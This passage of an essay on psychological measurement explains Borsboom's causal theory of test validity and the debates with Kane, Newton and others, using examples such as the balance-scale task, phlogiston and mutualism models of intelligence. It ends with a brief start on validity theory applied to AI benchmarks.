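2. If an attribute exists but variations in it do not cause variations in the scores, the test measures something else or nothing at all.
3. If an attribute exists and variations in it do cause variations in the scores, the test measures it.
4. A test is valid for an attribute if and only if it measures that attribute.
5. Therefore, a test is valid for an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores.

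The fourth premise is essentially Truman Kelley's definition of 1927. Borsboom thinks Kelley was right and that later theorists overcomplicated the subject. He expects many readers to reply that they tell their students this all the time, but he says it's hard to find stated explicitly in the previous two decades of work on validity.

A test can fail the causal condition even if nobody doubts that the attribute exists. McCullough (2017), in *When is a Measure of Oxytocin No Such Thing?*, applies the definition to laboratory tests for oxytocin, a hormone. If such a test works, adding oxytocin to a sample changes the test's result, and a researcher can use the change to work out how much was added. McCullough and some other researchers argue that some of the most popular methods don't allow this. If they are right, those methods are not valid for measuring oxytocin.

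The definition also has consequences that contradict what most psychologists learn about validity. Borsboom concludes that validity does not come in degrees. Differences in temperature either cause differences in a thermometer's readings or they don't. A cheap thermometer that is often two degrees out is much less accurate than an expensive one, but equally valid. Unreliability and bias do not directly affect validity either. He leaves the question of how well a test measures its attribute to psychometricians, who he thinks have better methods for answering it.

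### Property and judgment

Borsboom and colleagues say in the summary of their 2004 article that they are concerned with ontology, reference and causality, whereas the prevailing theory of validity is concerned with epistemology, meaning and correlation. Ontology is the study of what exists, and epistemology is the study of how we can know about it. For example, whether differences in intelligence cause differences in IQ scores is an ontological question, while how a psychologist could find out is an epistemological one.

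Borsboom thinks validity theorists went wrong by looking for something that all good ways of checking a test have in common. Scientists measure length, blood pressure, brain size and intelligence by very different methods and for very different reasons. According to Borsboom, these procedures share only the assumption that some attribute plays a causal part in producing the result. Theorists who overlooked this assumption ended up with a list of research methods and gave each its own kind of validity. Asking people what they think of a test became "face validity", and checking whether it predicts anything interesting became "predictive validity". Borsboom considers everything on the list a kind of validation, not a kind of validity. Later theorists found the list unwieldy and combined everything on it into one very large concept.

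The distinction explains why the authors reject Messick's definition of validity as an integrated judgment of the evidence. Suppose a school has used a reading test for ten years, and a new study shows that pupils can answer most of the questions without reading the passages. If validity is a judgment based on the evidence, the test was reasonably valid until the study appeared and then became less valid. But the questions have not changed, and pupils could always have skipped the passages. On the causal view, the study corrected a mistake about the test. Borsboom writes that validity "is not a judgment at all" but the property that people are judging, so even a careful judgment based on good evidence can be wrong.

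Borsboom and colleagues also attach validity to the test instead of to an interpretation of its scores. In *Validity and Truth*, they accept that psychologists doing research use evidence to support an interpretation, such as "IQ-scores measure intelligence". However, they think a correct interpretation can already be called "true", so "valid" would be superfluous if it meant the same thing. They prefer to use "valid" for the test, as most people who develop and use tests already do.

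### Reference and meaning

Borsboom objects that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's nomological network gives "intelligence" a meaning but does not require it to refer to anything. He explains the difference with an example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege, in which "the morning star" and "the evening star" have different meanings but both refer to Venus.

Suppose the network contains only two laws, one linking intelligence to more general knowledge and the other linking it to less criminal behaviour. A psychologist gives people an IQ test and finds that the scores correlate at 0.5 with a test of general knowledge and at −0.4 with months spent in prison. The results match the network, so the test has construct validity. But plenty of other things might show the same pattern, probably including years of schooling and perhaps parental income. Cronbach and Meehl knew that networks in psychology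 were vague, but they took this to mean that the definitions of constructs would also be vague. Borsboom thinks the problem is more serious, because a description that fits many different things can't identify which of them the test is supposed to measure. A physicist's network might be detailed enough to pick out a single quantity, but Borsboom thinks no psychologist has one like that.

He also doesn't think psychologists should have to wait for one. Detailed laws normally come from research, and a psychologist should be free to suspect that IQ tests measure intelligence long before anyone has worked out the laws of intelligence. To say this, she has to use "intelligence" as a name for something in the world that she may know little about.

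Cronbach, Meehl and Messick all tell researchers to rule out rival hypotheses, such as that a test of anxiety really measures ambition. Borsboom argues that, for an intelligence test, such hypotheses only make sense as rivals to the claim that differences in intelligence produce the differences in scores. They can't be rivals to the claim that the test is useful, because a test can be useful for reasons unrelated to what it measures. His example is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, whose big, heavy box would be very useful for hitting people on the head. He concludes that validity has always consisted in the truth of the causal claim.

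This argument works well against a strict positivist, who refuses to let theoretical words refer to anything, but less well against Cronbach and Meehl, whose paper left room for real attributes. Borsboom acknowledges that some early readers took the paper in a realist way. On that reading, a match between the network and the data is still evidence that the test measures what it should, but validity doesn't consist in that match.

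### Causality and correlation

Borsboom is harsher about the idea that validity is a correlation between a test and a criterion, which he calls "one of the most serious mistakes ever made" in the theory of psychological measurement. The psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. Almost everything in the social sciences correlates at least slightly with everything else, so by that definition almost every test would be slightly valid for almost everything. The causal definition avoids this result, or at least most of it, because there are far fewer causes than correlations.

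Even a perfect correlation would not be enough to make a test valid. Borsboom asks us to imagine that the loudness of thunder correlates perfectly with the intensity of lightning. The two would correlate because the same electrical discharge produces both, but a microphone that picks up thunder still does not measure lightning. The example contradicts the claim, made by some psychologists, that two constructs with a perfect correlation must be the same construct under two names.

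Correlations also depend on which people or things we compare. If validity were a correlation, the bathroom scale would be somewhat valid for measuring vocabulary among schoolchildren, but probably not among adults. And if ten thermometers hang in ten rooms that are all at exactly 20 °C, their readings differ only by error and correlate with nothing. They still measure temperature, because their readings would differ if the temperatures did. So the definition of validity has to cover how differences in the attribute would affect the readings, and not only the differences that exist in a particular group.

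### A theory of how people answer

If validity is a causal relation, most validation research is misdirected. Psychologists usually validate a new test by correlating its scores with scores on other tests. Borsboom and colleagues say in their 2004 article that validation should instead be directed at "the processes that convey the effect of the measured attribute on the test scores". On this view, correlations can make the claim that a test measures anxiety more or less plausible, but they can't show how differences in anxiety lead to different answers. To show that, researchers need a theory of the response process, the events between the presentation of an item and the answer.

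The balance-scale task from developmental psychology is one test with such a theory behind it. A child looks at a beam with pegs spaced evenly on either side of the middle. The experimenter holds the beam still, puts weights on some of the pegs, and asks which side will go down when she lets go. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights by their distance from the middle on each side and compare the results. In the 1970s, the psychologist Robert Siegler proposed that children go through a series of simpler rules before they learn this. Some look only at the number of weights. Others also look at distance, but only when both sides have the same number of weights. Others always consider both, but have to guess when one side has more weights and the other has its weights farther from the middle.

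Each rule predicts a different pattern of answers. In the table, "3 at 2" means three weights on the second peg from the middle.

| Left | Right | Result | Weight only | Distance if weights are equal | Both, guess in a conflict | Multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 at 2 | 2 at 2 | Left goes down | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 3 at 2 | 3 at 4 | Right goes down | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
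| 4 at 2 | 2 at 3 | Left goes down | Correct | Correct | Guess | Correct |
| 3 at 1 | 2 at 4 | Right goes down | Wrong | Wrong | Guess | Correct |
| 4 at 1 | 2 at 2 | Balances | Wrong | Wrong | Guess | Correct |
| | | Expected total | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The theory predicts the errors as well as the correct answers. A child who looks only at weight should say that the beam will balance in the second problem and that the left side will go down in the last two. The theory also predicts that some children will get worse at the third problem as they develop. A child who ignores distance always gets that problem right, but an older child who has noticed that distance matters has to guess and is right only about one time in three. Someone who assumed only that more ability leads to more correct answers would not expect this decline.

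Much of this is lost in the total score. Children who use distance only when the weights are equal and children who guess in a conflict both score 3 on average. A psychologist can tell the two groups apart by their individual answers, because the first group always gets the third problem right and the last two wrong. She can also use the answers to test rules proposed later. For example, a child who adds weight and distance instead of multiplying them will get only the last problem wrong, since 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2.

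It's fairly clear what validity would mean for this test. The attribute is the rule a child uses, and children who use different rules give different answers because of the rules. The theory also applies to individuals, since a child who learns a new rule should start to give different answers.

Psychometric techniques can help sort the children into groups, but they can't supply the theory. The third problem is useful because someone had already worked out that children might ignore distance. If the test contained only problems like the first, in which both sets of weights are at the same distance from the middle, every child would get everything right and no statistical analysis could reveal the rules. A good fit isn't enough either, because coin tosses can fit the Rasch model perfectly. Borsboom also thinks that psychometricians usually require a test to measure a single dimension because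 they want to measure one thing at a time, when they should have a psychological reason to expect one dimension.

Intelligence is a much harder case. In 2003, Borsboom and colleagues described Einstein taking an IQ test in which he has to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the question, holds the numbers in working memory, and tries a few rules. Then he notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, remembers the name Fibonacci, and writes 13. They ask where in this process his intelligence came in, and answer "nowhere". Memory, perception and insight all played a part, but general intelligence is a concept for describing how Einstein differs from other people.

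This is in tension with the definition they published a year later. In his dissertation, Borsboom writes that the attribute must play a causal role somewhere in the chain of events that leads to the score. If intelligence appears nowhere in the events that lead to 13, it is hard to see how a theory of those events could show that an IQ test measures it. Borsboom answers that variation in an attribute can cause variation in scores even if the attribute does nothing inside any individual. For example, differences in memory and in how people look for rules may together make up the differences in general intelligence. The 2003 article cites Susan Embretson, who built latent variable models from theories of the cognitive processes involved in answering items, and showed how a single latent variable can arise from many separate processes.

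### How much the argument establishes

The argument depends mainly on its second premise, that a test measures an attribute only if differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. The first premise adds little, because an attribute that doesn't exist can't cause anything. Borsboom supports the second premise mostly by showing that correlation is not enough and that measurement has a direction, from the world to the instrument. He finds it "very difficult" to see this direction as anything other than causal. The causal reading seems right for thermometers and oxytocin tests, but this doesn't prove that no other relation could work.

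The fourth premise is partly a decision about how to use the word "valid". Kane uses it to mean that the evidence supports an interpretation of the scores, so he could agree that a placement test measures no single attribute and still call the college's interpretation valid.

The third premise makes a test valid for too many things. Tiredness exists, and differences in it cause differences in algebra scores, so by this premise an algebra test is a valid test of tiredness. Borsboom separates whether a test measures something from how well it does so, so he could accept this and add that it is a very bad test of tiredness. But then a test will be valid for everything that affects its scores, including the lighting in the room, which is close to the view of Guilford's that he found absurd. He could avoid this by requiring that only the intended attribute affect the scores, but he considers that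 unrealistic for psychological tests.

When the authors say that an attribute exists, they mean at least that it exists whether or not anyone measures it. They don't require every detail of the theory about it to be correct, since one can believe in electrons while regarding theories of electrons as simplified. They also don't require the attribute to be inside each person. In the 2003 article, they suggest that a stable trait such as general intelligence might be an emergent property, which belongs to a population but to none of its members.

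If an attribute can exist in that sense, the first condition of the definition is fairly easy to meet. In one of the authors' examples, John and his nephew Peter are equally intelligent and both fail the same item, John because he has trouble remembering patterns and Peter because he has trouble imagining rotated shapes. If their general intelligence is a position on a scale that describes how people differ, it exists, but memory and spatial imagination seem to be the only causes of their failures. General intelligence starts to look like socioeconomic status, a summary of several things that each have their own effects. If "exists" instead means that a single property affects the answers of everyone who has more or less of it, as temperature affects every thermometer, the definition is much harder to meet. The rules that children use on the balance scale might meet it, but nobody had shown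 by 2004 that general intelligence does.

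## Objections to the causal definition and the replies, 2006 to 2024

The causal definition did not replace the one in the American *Standards*, whose 2014 edition still ties validity to interpretations and uses of scores. Kane accepted that attributes sometimes cause test scores but doubted that a definition of validity should require them to.

### How much researchers can know

Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, complained that psychologists ask good questions about how a test works and then label them "construct validity" instead of answering them. One of his examples is the Implicit Association Test, which its makers intended to measure implicit preferences, including racial ones. People sort faces and words on a computer screen as fast as they can. Someone with an implicit preference for white people should be faster when white faces share a category with positive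 words than when they share one with negative words. The 1998 article that introduced the test gave no model of how a preference produces these response times. More than 420 publications had cited the article by the time Borsboom wrote, but eight years passed before anyone published a detailed psychometric analysis of the test, which suggested that the scoring was quite problematic.

Borsboom wanted researchers to begin by explaining how the attribute produces the scores. Kane replied in the same issue of the journal, in a comment titled *In Praise of Pluralism*. He was comfortable with the claim that an attribute causes people's performance if someone could justify it, but he thought that in many cases it was not the best interpretation. He also wrote that an account of how an attribute produces its effects is "not the first step, but one of the last steps in a research program".

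Suppose a psychologist wants to build an intelligence test. She can rule out some tasks as clearly irrelevant, such as running a mile, but no theory tells her exactly which ones to include. She will probably collect some that seem to need intelligence and fit a standard item response model to the answers. Kane points out that the resulting scale gets most or all of its meaning from the tasks she happened to choose. She can't conclude from the label "intelligence" that high scorers will do well at anything else, so she has to check. He also mentions Susan Embretson's alternative of taking an established test and working out afterwards how people answer its items.

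Borsboom had remarked that no physicists are still trying to find out whether metre sticks really measure length, so he saw no reason for validity to be such an enormous problem in psychology. Kane replied that scientists once defined length operationally, by a platinum–iridium bar in Paris, and that this definition is still adequate in many contexts. Lee Anna Clark, a psychologist who has developed several tests, suggested that some psychologists apparently couldn't tell validating a measure of intelligence from validating a measure of length.

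In his rejoinder, Borsboom accepted much of what Kane had written, "as long as everybody knows what they are doing". In his experience, people often didn't know, and they assumed that a test must have some validity because its scores showed a reasonable pattern of correlations. He also thought that if everyone agreed psychology needed stronger theories, psychologists should try to develop them instead of settling for second best.

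Three years later, Borsboom (2009) gave a more philosophical answer in *Educational Measurement (4th ed.)*, his review of the American handbook of that name. He noted that the word "validity" appeared constantly in the handbook without being defined. Kane and the editor, Robert Brennan, seemed to think they didn't need to specify conditions for validity because nobody could attain it. Borsboom compared validity with truth. We can define a true statement as one that corresponds to the facts without saying what evidence would entitle anyone to believe it. Likewise, we can define a valid test as one that is sensitive to differences in the attribute it is meant to measure, without saying how anyone could find this out. In his view, defining validity is easy, deciding which tests are plausibly valid is harder, and specifying in general what would prove validity is somewhere between hard and impossible.

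Borsboom has the stronger argument about the definition. If differences in anxiety produce differences in questionnaire scores, they do so whether or not any psychologist can demonstrate it. But Kane can accept this, and his objection is stronger as a point about practice. Borsboom wrote in 2006 that a scientific discipline should hesitate to release tests when nobody knows what they measure or how they work. A college that has to place two thousand students in mathematics courses by September can't wait for a theory of algebraic thinking. It can at least use Kane's chain of inferences to decide what to check in the meantime.

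### Fairness and consequences

Kane's comment also accused Borsboom of overlooking the social side of test bias. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the attribute have the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to. It has prediction invariance if people with the same score go on to do equally well at something else, such as a course, whatever their group. The 1999 *Standards* reported a broadly accepted definition by which a test with prediction invariance has no bias. Borsboom called this a mistake because Roger Millsap had shown in 1997 that the two conditions usually conflict when the groups differ on average.

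For example, imagine two groups of students whose mathematical skill averages 50 and 60, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. A test measures skill equally well in both groups, and skill accounts for 80% of the variance in scores within each. One student from each group scores 55. Scores depend partly on luck, so the best estimate of a student's skill lies between the student's score and the group's average:

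- First group: 50 + 0.8 × (55 − 50) = 54
- Second group: 60 + 0.8 × (55 − 60) = 56

If calculus grades depend on skill, the second student will probably do slightly better than the first, even though the test is equally accurate for both groups. To make the predictions equal, the test would have to give equally skilled students from the two groups different scores on average.

Kane didn't dispute the mathematics, but he argued that an employer or university whose test predicts differently for different groups has a social, political and ethical problem, whatever the test measures. His argument is compatible with the mathematical one, and defenders of the causal definition say much the same about the consequences of testing in general. Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, separate three questions that Messick's successors combine: whether a test measures its attribute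 (a question of fact), whether researchers have good grounds for an interpretation (a question of evidence), and whether anyone ought to use the test (a question of ethics).

The monster in their title is the single judgment that is supposed to cover all of this. They argue that a strength in one area can't make up for a weakness in another. For example, an IQ test does not become more accurate because its use has benefited society, and accurate measurement does not excuse a crime. They also cite Gregory Cizek's observation that there is no evidence that anyone has ever produced the integrated evaluation the theory calls for.

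Shepard (2016) takes a broader view. She thinks validity research can examine both the intended and unintended effects of a test without studying everything else that influences how people use the results.

The causal definition separates the questions, which makes it easier to say that the kindergarten readiness tests in Shepard's earlier example might be valid but that the schools were still wrong to hold children back because of them. The disadvantage is that "valid" sounds like approval. A publisher could truthfully advertise a valid test whose main use harms children, and the schools that bought it might not ask any further questions. In the United States, lawyers also have to defend the validity of tests in court. Borsboom wrote in his 2009 review that this makes it much easier to understand how American testers came to think about validity as they do.

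Borsboom and Wijsen concede that for most educational tests it's hard to identify a single thing that the test measures, because the questions often draw on knowledge from several fields. They don't think this is a reason to weaken the definition. But if they are right about these tests, then for many of them the question of use is the only one of the three that has a clear answer.

### The phlogiston argument

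Defenders of the causal definition also argued that absurd results follow from the alternative view, that validity belongs to interpretations and reflects the strength of the evidence for them. Borsboom, Cramer and Kievit (2009) pointed out in *The end of construct validity* that, on this view, an interpretation can be highly valid even if it denies that the test measures anything.

A test from Borsboom's review of the same year shows how this could happen. The test multiplies a person's year of birth by their height and divides the result by the square root of their postal code. Someone born in 1990 who is 170 cm tall and lives in postal code 10000 gets a score of 3,383. "This score does not measure any attribute" is an interpretation of the score, and the evidence for it is excellent. If validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, this interpretation is highly valid.

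Borsboom and colleagues' better-known example is phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning released. The theory linked phlogiston to many observations. Charcoal leaves very little ash, so chemists concluded that it consisted largely of phlogiston. A candle goes out in a closed jar, supposedly because the air can absorb only a limited amount of phlogiston. Heating the powdery residue of a burnt metal with charcoal turns it back into metal, which made sense if the charcoal returned the lost phlogiston. These links formed a nomological network of the kind Cronbach and Meehl described, and much of it fitted the data, although its central term referred to nothing. Construct validity theory, they argue, implies that interpretations of phlogiston measurements were valid at the time and became invalid when chemists gave up the theory. On their own view, no test was ever valid for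 measuring phlogiston, because phlogiston never existed.

The chemist Joseph Priestley tested the quality of air by mixing it with another gas, now called nitric oxide, over water and observing how much the volume shrank. The less it shrank, the more phlogiston he thought the air contained. Chemists now attribute the shrinkage to oxygen, which combines with nitric oxide to form a gas that dissolves in water. By the causal definition, Priestley's procedure was always a valid test for oxygen, not phlogiston. That explains why it gave useful results to people who had the wrong theory.

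Borsboom and Markus (2013), in *Truth and evidence in validity theory*, turned the phlogiston example against Kane. If validity depends on how well the evidence supports a claim, then eighteenth-century phlogiston interpretations seem to have been valid, since the evidence for them was strong. They thought this neglected something important about validity, but also suggested ways Kane's theory could meet the challenge.

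One possible response is to accept the conclusion. A jury can be justified in convicting an innocent man if all the evidence points to him. If "valid" means "well supported", the chemists' interpretations were likewise valid even though they were false.

Paul Newton, a British researcher on educational assessment, thought the difficulty was not a fundamental flaw, as long as theorists define validity clearly enough. In the presentation *The importance of ideas*, Newton contrasts validity as measurement with validity as the strength of an argument. His 2012 proposal combines elements of both. He applies the word "valid" to decision-making procedures and requires a sufficiently strong argument that the assessment can measure the attribute on which the decision depends. For example, a college's placement procedure would be valid if the college had a strong argument that its test measures the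 algebra students need for calculus. In *Whose consensus is it anyway* (2012), Borsboom describes this as an attempt to bring measurement back into the definition while keeping validity a matter of interpretations.

Newton's proposal handles the postal-code score, because nobody has a good argument that it measures anything. It handles phlogiston less well, because a chemist in 1770 could have given a strong argument for the false conclusion that he was measuring phlogiston. The phlogiston example therefore shows that having strong evidence for a measurement is different from measuring something, but it doesn't show which of the two should be called "valid".

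### Whether the attribute has to exist

Borgstede, Buntins and Eggert raise a more radical objection in *Clarifying the concept of validity*. Like Borsboom, they are interested in the traditional question of whether a test measures what it should, but they think the attribute only has to be well defined and need not exist.

The argument uses a set of stones and a beam scale as an example. If stone A pushes its pan down against stone B, we give A the larger number. If we can number all the stones so that the numbers always agree with the scale, we have measured their weight, and "weight" just means the property that these numbers express. If we can't, we haven't measured anything. On this argument, we can't successfully measure something and then find that it was the wrong thing. Likewise, if the Rasch model fits the answers to an intelligence test, the test would measure "intelligence" in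 the sense of the ability to solve items like these.

On this account, to ask whether the test really measures intelligence is to ask whether the technical term matches the everyday word, and scientists shouldn't worry much about that. Physicists use "work" in a sense that has little to do with "work-life balance", and nobody thinks this is a problem with physics.

A measurement can be orderly and still be wrong. Suppose someone hides identical magnets under both pans of the scale, and some of the stones contain iron. The scale might still put all the stones in a consistent order, but a small stone full of iron could come out above a heavier piece of granite. Borgstede and colleagues would have to say that we had measured a different property and given it a misleading name. Most people would say that the scale had measured weight incorrectly, and they could use a theory of gravity and magnetism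 to explain why. Similarly, coin tosses can fit the Rasch model perfectly, so if good fit were enough for measurement, they would measure an ability to toss heads. Requiring the attribute to exist and to cause the scores avoids both results.

### Attempts to reconcile the two views

*In Defense of an Instrument-Based Approach to Validity*, the philosopher Brian Hood's response to Newton's proposal, describes the definitions of Newton and Borsboom as "clearly incompatible". Newton applies the word "valid" to decision procedures, while Borsboom applies it to tests. A thermometer in a drawer can be valid by Borsboom's definition even if nobody has ever used it to make a decision.

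Hood had already discussed how the causal and interpretation-based views relate in a 2009 article on validity and scientific realism. The two definitions can't both be right about what "valid" means, but a psychologist can use ideas from both. She might hold that a test is valid if the attribute causes the scores, and then use Kane's approach to set out the assumptions behind that claim and test the doubtful ones. Kane is willing to accept causal interpretations given enough evidence, which suggests that he wouldn't object to her research, although he might object to how she uses the word "valid".

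Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 account is also closer to the causal view than the later disputes suggest. Ramminger and Jacobs observe in *Primacy of theory* that the 1955 account and the 2004 definition both treat validity as a criterion for successful measurement, despite their different philosophical assumptions.

Stone (2022), in *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology*, thinks that psychologists have confused construct validity with construct legitimacy. A measure has construct validity when it measures the construct it is intended to measure, whereas legitimacy is a feature of the construct itself. An anxiety questionnaire might therefore fail in two ways. It might measure ambition instead, in which case psychologists need a better questionnaire. Or "anxiety" might be a bad concept that lumps together unrelated conditions, in which case a better questionnaire won't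 help. The causal definition has a condition for each kind of failure, but a psychologist who is told only that a test is "not valid" won't know which condition it fails.

Although Stone defends the term "construct validity", her definition of it is much closer to Borsboom's than to Kane's, since it concerns what a measure actually measures. Her definition also doesn't refute the phlogiston argument. If there is no phlogiston, the construct is presumably not legitimate, and it's hard to see how an instrument could "in fact" measure it.

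The psychologist Brian Haig proposes a different repair in *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory*. He recommends that researchers give up nomological networks and evaluate theories by how well they explain things. He calls this construct validation and distinguishes it from test validation. He also gives an important role to abductive reasoning, in which a scientist looks for the hypothesis that would best explain some puzzling facts.

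Metals gain weight when they burn, which is hard to explain if burning removes phlogiston from them. A chemist who only wanted laws connecting phlogiston to observations could add the weight gain as another law, but one who wanted an explanation would have to compare the theory with its rival, in which the burning metal takes up oxygen. The oxygen theory explains both why the metal gets heavier and why some of the air disappears. Haig's approach gives researchers a better way to find out whether an attribute exists than checking a pattern of correlations. But they can only use it to choose among explanations that someone has thought of, so for a time phlogiston might have passed this test as well.

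### Eyesight, motivation and other causes

The causal condition may exclude too little, even if attributes cause scores. It doesn't specify how large the effect must be or what else may affect the scores, which is why an algebra test counted as a valid test of tiredness.

Suppose a vocabulary test is printed in small type. Among students, the scores have loadings of 0.8 on vocabulary, 0.3 on eyesight and 0.2 on motivation. If these three factors are unrelated, squaring the loadings gives each factor's share of the variance in scores. If older adults who differ three times as much in eyesight but are otherwise like the students take the same test, the variance due to eyesight is nine times as large, and the shares change considerably.

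| Source of differences in scores | Students | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 64% | 37% |
| Eyesight | 9% | 47% |
| Motivation | 4% | 2% |
| Everything else | 23% | 13% |

The percentages for the older adults don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding. The test is valid for vocabulary, eyesight and motivation in both groups under the causal definition. But differences in eyesight affect the older adults' scores more than differences in vocabulary do.

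According to Hood, Newton makes a closely related objection to Borsboom, that the quality of measurement can vary with the context, the group tested, how carefully people follow the procedure and how they use the results. Hood thinks that Newton's objections either are not serious or assume what they need to prove. He has a point in this case, since vocabulary has the same effect in both groups. An older adult who learns five hundred new words will gain as many points as a student who does. The other influences on scores vary more in one group than in the other, but Borsboom can describe that as a difference in the quality of measurement rather than in validity.

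This reply protects the definition but makes the word "valid" much less useful. Someone choosing a vocabulary test wants to know whether the scores depend mainly on vocabulary, and learning only that vocabulary has some effect on them doesn't help much.

Under a stricter condition, only the intended attribute could systematically affect the scores. Borsboom and his co-authors had described such a condition in *Validity and Truth*, for models with a single latent variable. The small type would then make the vocabulary test invalid, and almost every psychological test would probably be invalid for a similar reason. In *The end of construct validity*, Borsboom and colleagues define validity as sensitivity to variation in a "targeted attribute". Under this definition, the vocabulary test isn't a valid eyesight test, because eyesight isn't the target. But a vocabulary test would still count as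 valid even if vocabulary explained only 1% of the variance in its scores.

Another option is to treat validity as a matter of degree and report how much of the variance in scores the attribute explains in a particular group. Researchers who do this have to give up Borsboom's view that a test is simply valid or not and, as the table shows, the idea that validity belongs to the test alone. Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, in *Rethinking psychological measurement*, keep the causal account but distinguish a test's potential validity from its realised validity. A distinction like this is natural even for thermometers, since a good one can measure body temperature, but not in the mouth of someone who has just drunk hot tea.

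A theory of the response process would help more than any of these changes in wording. If we know that poor eyesight affects scores by making the questions hard to read, we can print them in larger type. If the older adults' scores then depend much less on their eyesight and just as much on their vocabulary, we have largely removed one cause without affecting the other. *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024) starts from the puzzle that people have strongly criticised psychological measurement throughout its history yet still use it widely. It may remain in use partly because a score with many causes is still useful when the intended cause has by far the largest effect.

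### Abilities that strengthen one another

In the vocabulary example, the intended attribute was at least among the causes of the test scores, but for intelligence it might not be. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Spearman attributed this to a general intelligence that affects performance on all of them. In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam proposed in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* that mental abilities instead help one another to grow. For example, a good memory helps a child learn words more quickly, and knowing more words makes it easier to reason about new problems. This explanation is called mutualism, after the biological term for a relationship in which species benefit each other.

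In their model, each ability grows according to

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* Σⱼ *Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ*/*Kᵢ*

where *xᵢ* is the current level of ability *i*, *aᵢ* is how fast it grows, and *Kᵢ* is the limit it would reach without any help. *Mᵢⱼ* is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when

*xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + Σⱼ *Mᵢⱼxⱼ*

that is, when each ability has reached its own limit plus the help it gets from the others.

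A small example has three abilities, and each helps each of the others with a strength of 0.2. Measured as distances from the average, their final levels are:

- memory = memory limit + 0.2 × (reasoning + vocabulary)
- reasoning = reasoning limit + 0.2 × (memory + vocabulary)
- vocabulary = vocabulary limit + 0.2 × (memory + reasoning)

If a person's memory limit is 18 points above average and her limits for reasoning and vocabulary are average, her memory ends up 20 points above average and her reasoning and vocabulary each end up 5 points above. These values satisfy the equations, since 18 + 0.2 × (5 + 5) = 20 for memory and 0 + 0.2 × (20 + 5) = 5 for each of the other two.

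So each final level depends four times as much on the ability's own limit as on either of the other two limits. Memory, for instance, is proportional to

4 × memory limit + reasoning limit + vocabulary limit

Now suppose that the three limits are unrelated across people and that each has a variance of 1. The variance of each final level is then 4² + 1² + 1² = 18. The covariance of memory and reasoning is (4 × 1) + (1 × 4) + (1 × 1) = 9. Their correlation is therefore 9/18 = 0.5, and the other two correlations are the same.

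A psychologist who saw only these correlations could fit a reflective model with one latent variable. With three correlations of 0.5, the square of each loading is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.5, so each test would load at about 0.71 on "general intelligence". The model would fit perfectly, even though no general intelligence helped produce the scores.

Telling the two explanations apart would require an intervention, such as training someone's memory. If general intelligence is the only thing that connects the three abilities, the training should leave reasoning and vocabulary unchanged, but if mutualism is right, it should eventually improve all three. The model proves that the correlations that led Spearman to propose general intelligence are not enough to establish it, though general intelligence may still exist.

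If mutualism is right, a memory test can still be valid for memory under the causal definition, but an intelligence test can't be valid for general intelligence in Spearman's sense, because there would be no such cause. "General intelligence" could instead name the total of a person's memory, reasoning and vocabulary. That total exists, but it is a formative index, like socioeconomic status, which means that it is high because the three abilities are good and doesn't cause them to be good.

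In his 2009 review, Borsboom reaches this conclusion about composite scores in general. If no single attribute lies behind all the items, he writes, we should admit that the test measures no construct, or perhaps that it measures very many. He would reserve the word "measurement" for scores that fit a reflective model. A composite can still be informative. In the example, the total of a person's memory and reasoning scores correlates at 0.58 with their vocabulary. An employer could reasonably use that total to predict vocabulary, though they might be wrong to call it a measurement.

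### Symptoms that cause one another

Borsboom himself helped to develop a similar theory of mental disorders. Many psychologists have thought of depression as a condition that causes sadness, sleeplessness, tiredness and poor concentration, much as a lung tumour can cause both a cough and chest pain. Removing the tumour may cure both. In *A Network Theory of Mental Disorders* (2017), Borsboom proposed that the symptoms cause one another, so the theory doesn't need a separate condition that produces them all. For example, someone who loses their job may sleep badly, which makes them tired, so they can't concentrate and fall behind with everything. Worrying about this keeps them awake. If the connections are strong enough, the symptoms can keep each other going long after the person has found another job.

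Depression questionnaires typically ask about each symptom and add up the answers. If the network theory is correct, the question about sleep can still be valid for sleeplessness, since people who sleep badly will tend to say so. But the total isn't valid for depression if "depression" means a common cause of the symptoms.

A defender of the questionnaire could reply that depression is the state of the whole network. That state exists, and differences in it cause differences in the answers, so the questionnaire seems to meet both conditions of the definition. But the total score leaves out most of the information about the state. One patient might be sleepless, tired and unable to concentrate, and another sad, tired and unable to concentrate. Both would score 3, but only the first might recover with help for their sleep. If the network state includes the symptoms themselves, the total also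 reflects several causes with separate effects, which Borsboom described as measuring very many constructs or none.

A psychologist can judge which questions belong in a depression questionnaire without supposing that depression causes its symptoms. Cramer (2012), in *Why the Item “23 +1” Is Not in a Depression Questionnaire*, discusses validity from the network perspective. An arithmetic question would be out of place because getting it wrong isn't a symptom of depression. A questionnaire could therefore cover the right symptoms, record each accurately and predict who will need treatment, but by Borsboom's standard its total would still be a composite and not a measurement of depression.

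## Validity theory reaches AI benchmarks, 2021 to 2025

AI researchers adopted benchmarks partly to get away from large claims about intelligence. In the 1960s, American researchers promised that machines would translate languages and recognise objects within a few months or years, but they never came close. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, one of the main funders of this work, began in the late 1980s to have researchers compete on narrow problems with shared data, and judged their programs on examples held back for testing.

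In MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, a program has to identify handwritten digits in small pictures, and the best programs now get about 99.87% right. An engineer can use that figure to choose a program for reading postal codes without asking whether the program has an attribute called digit-reading ability.

### From datasets to measures of intelligence

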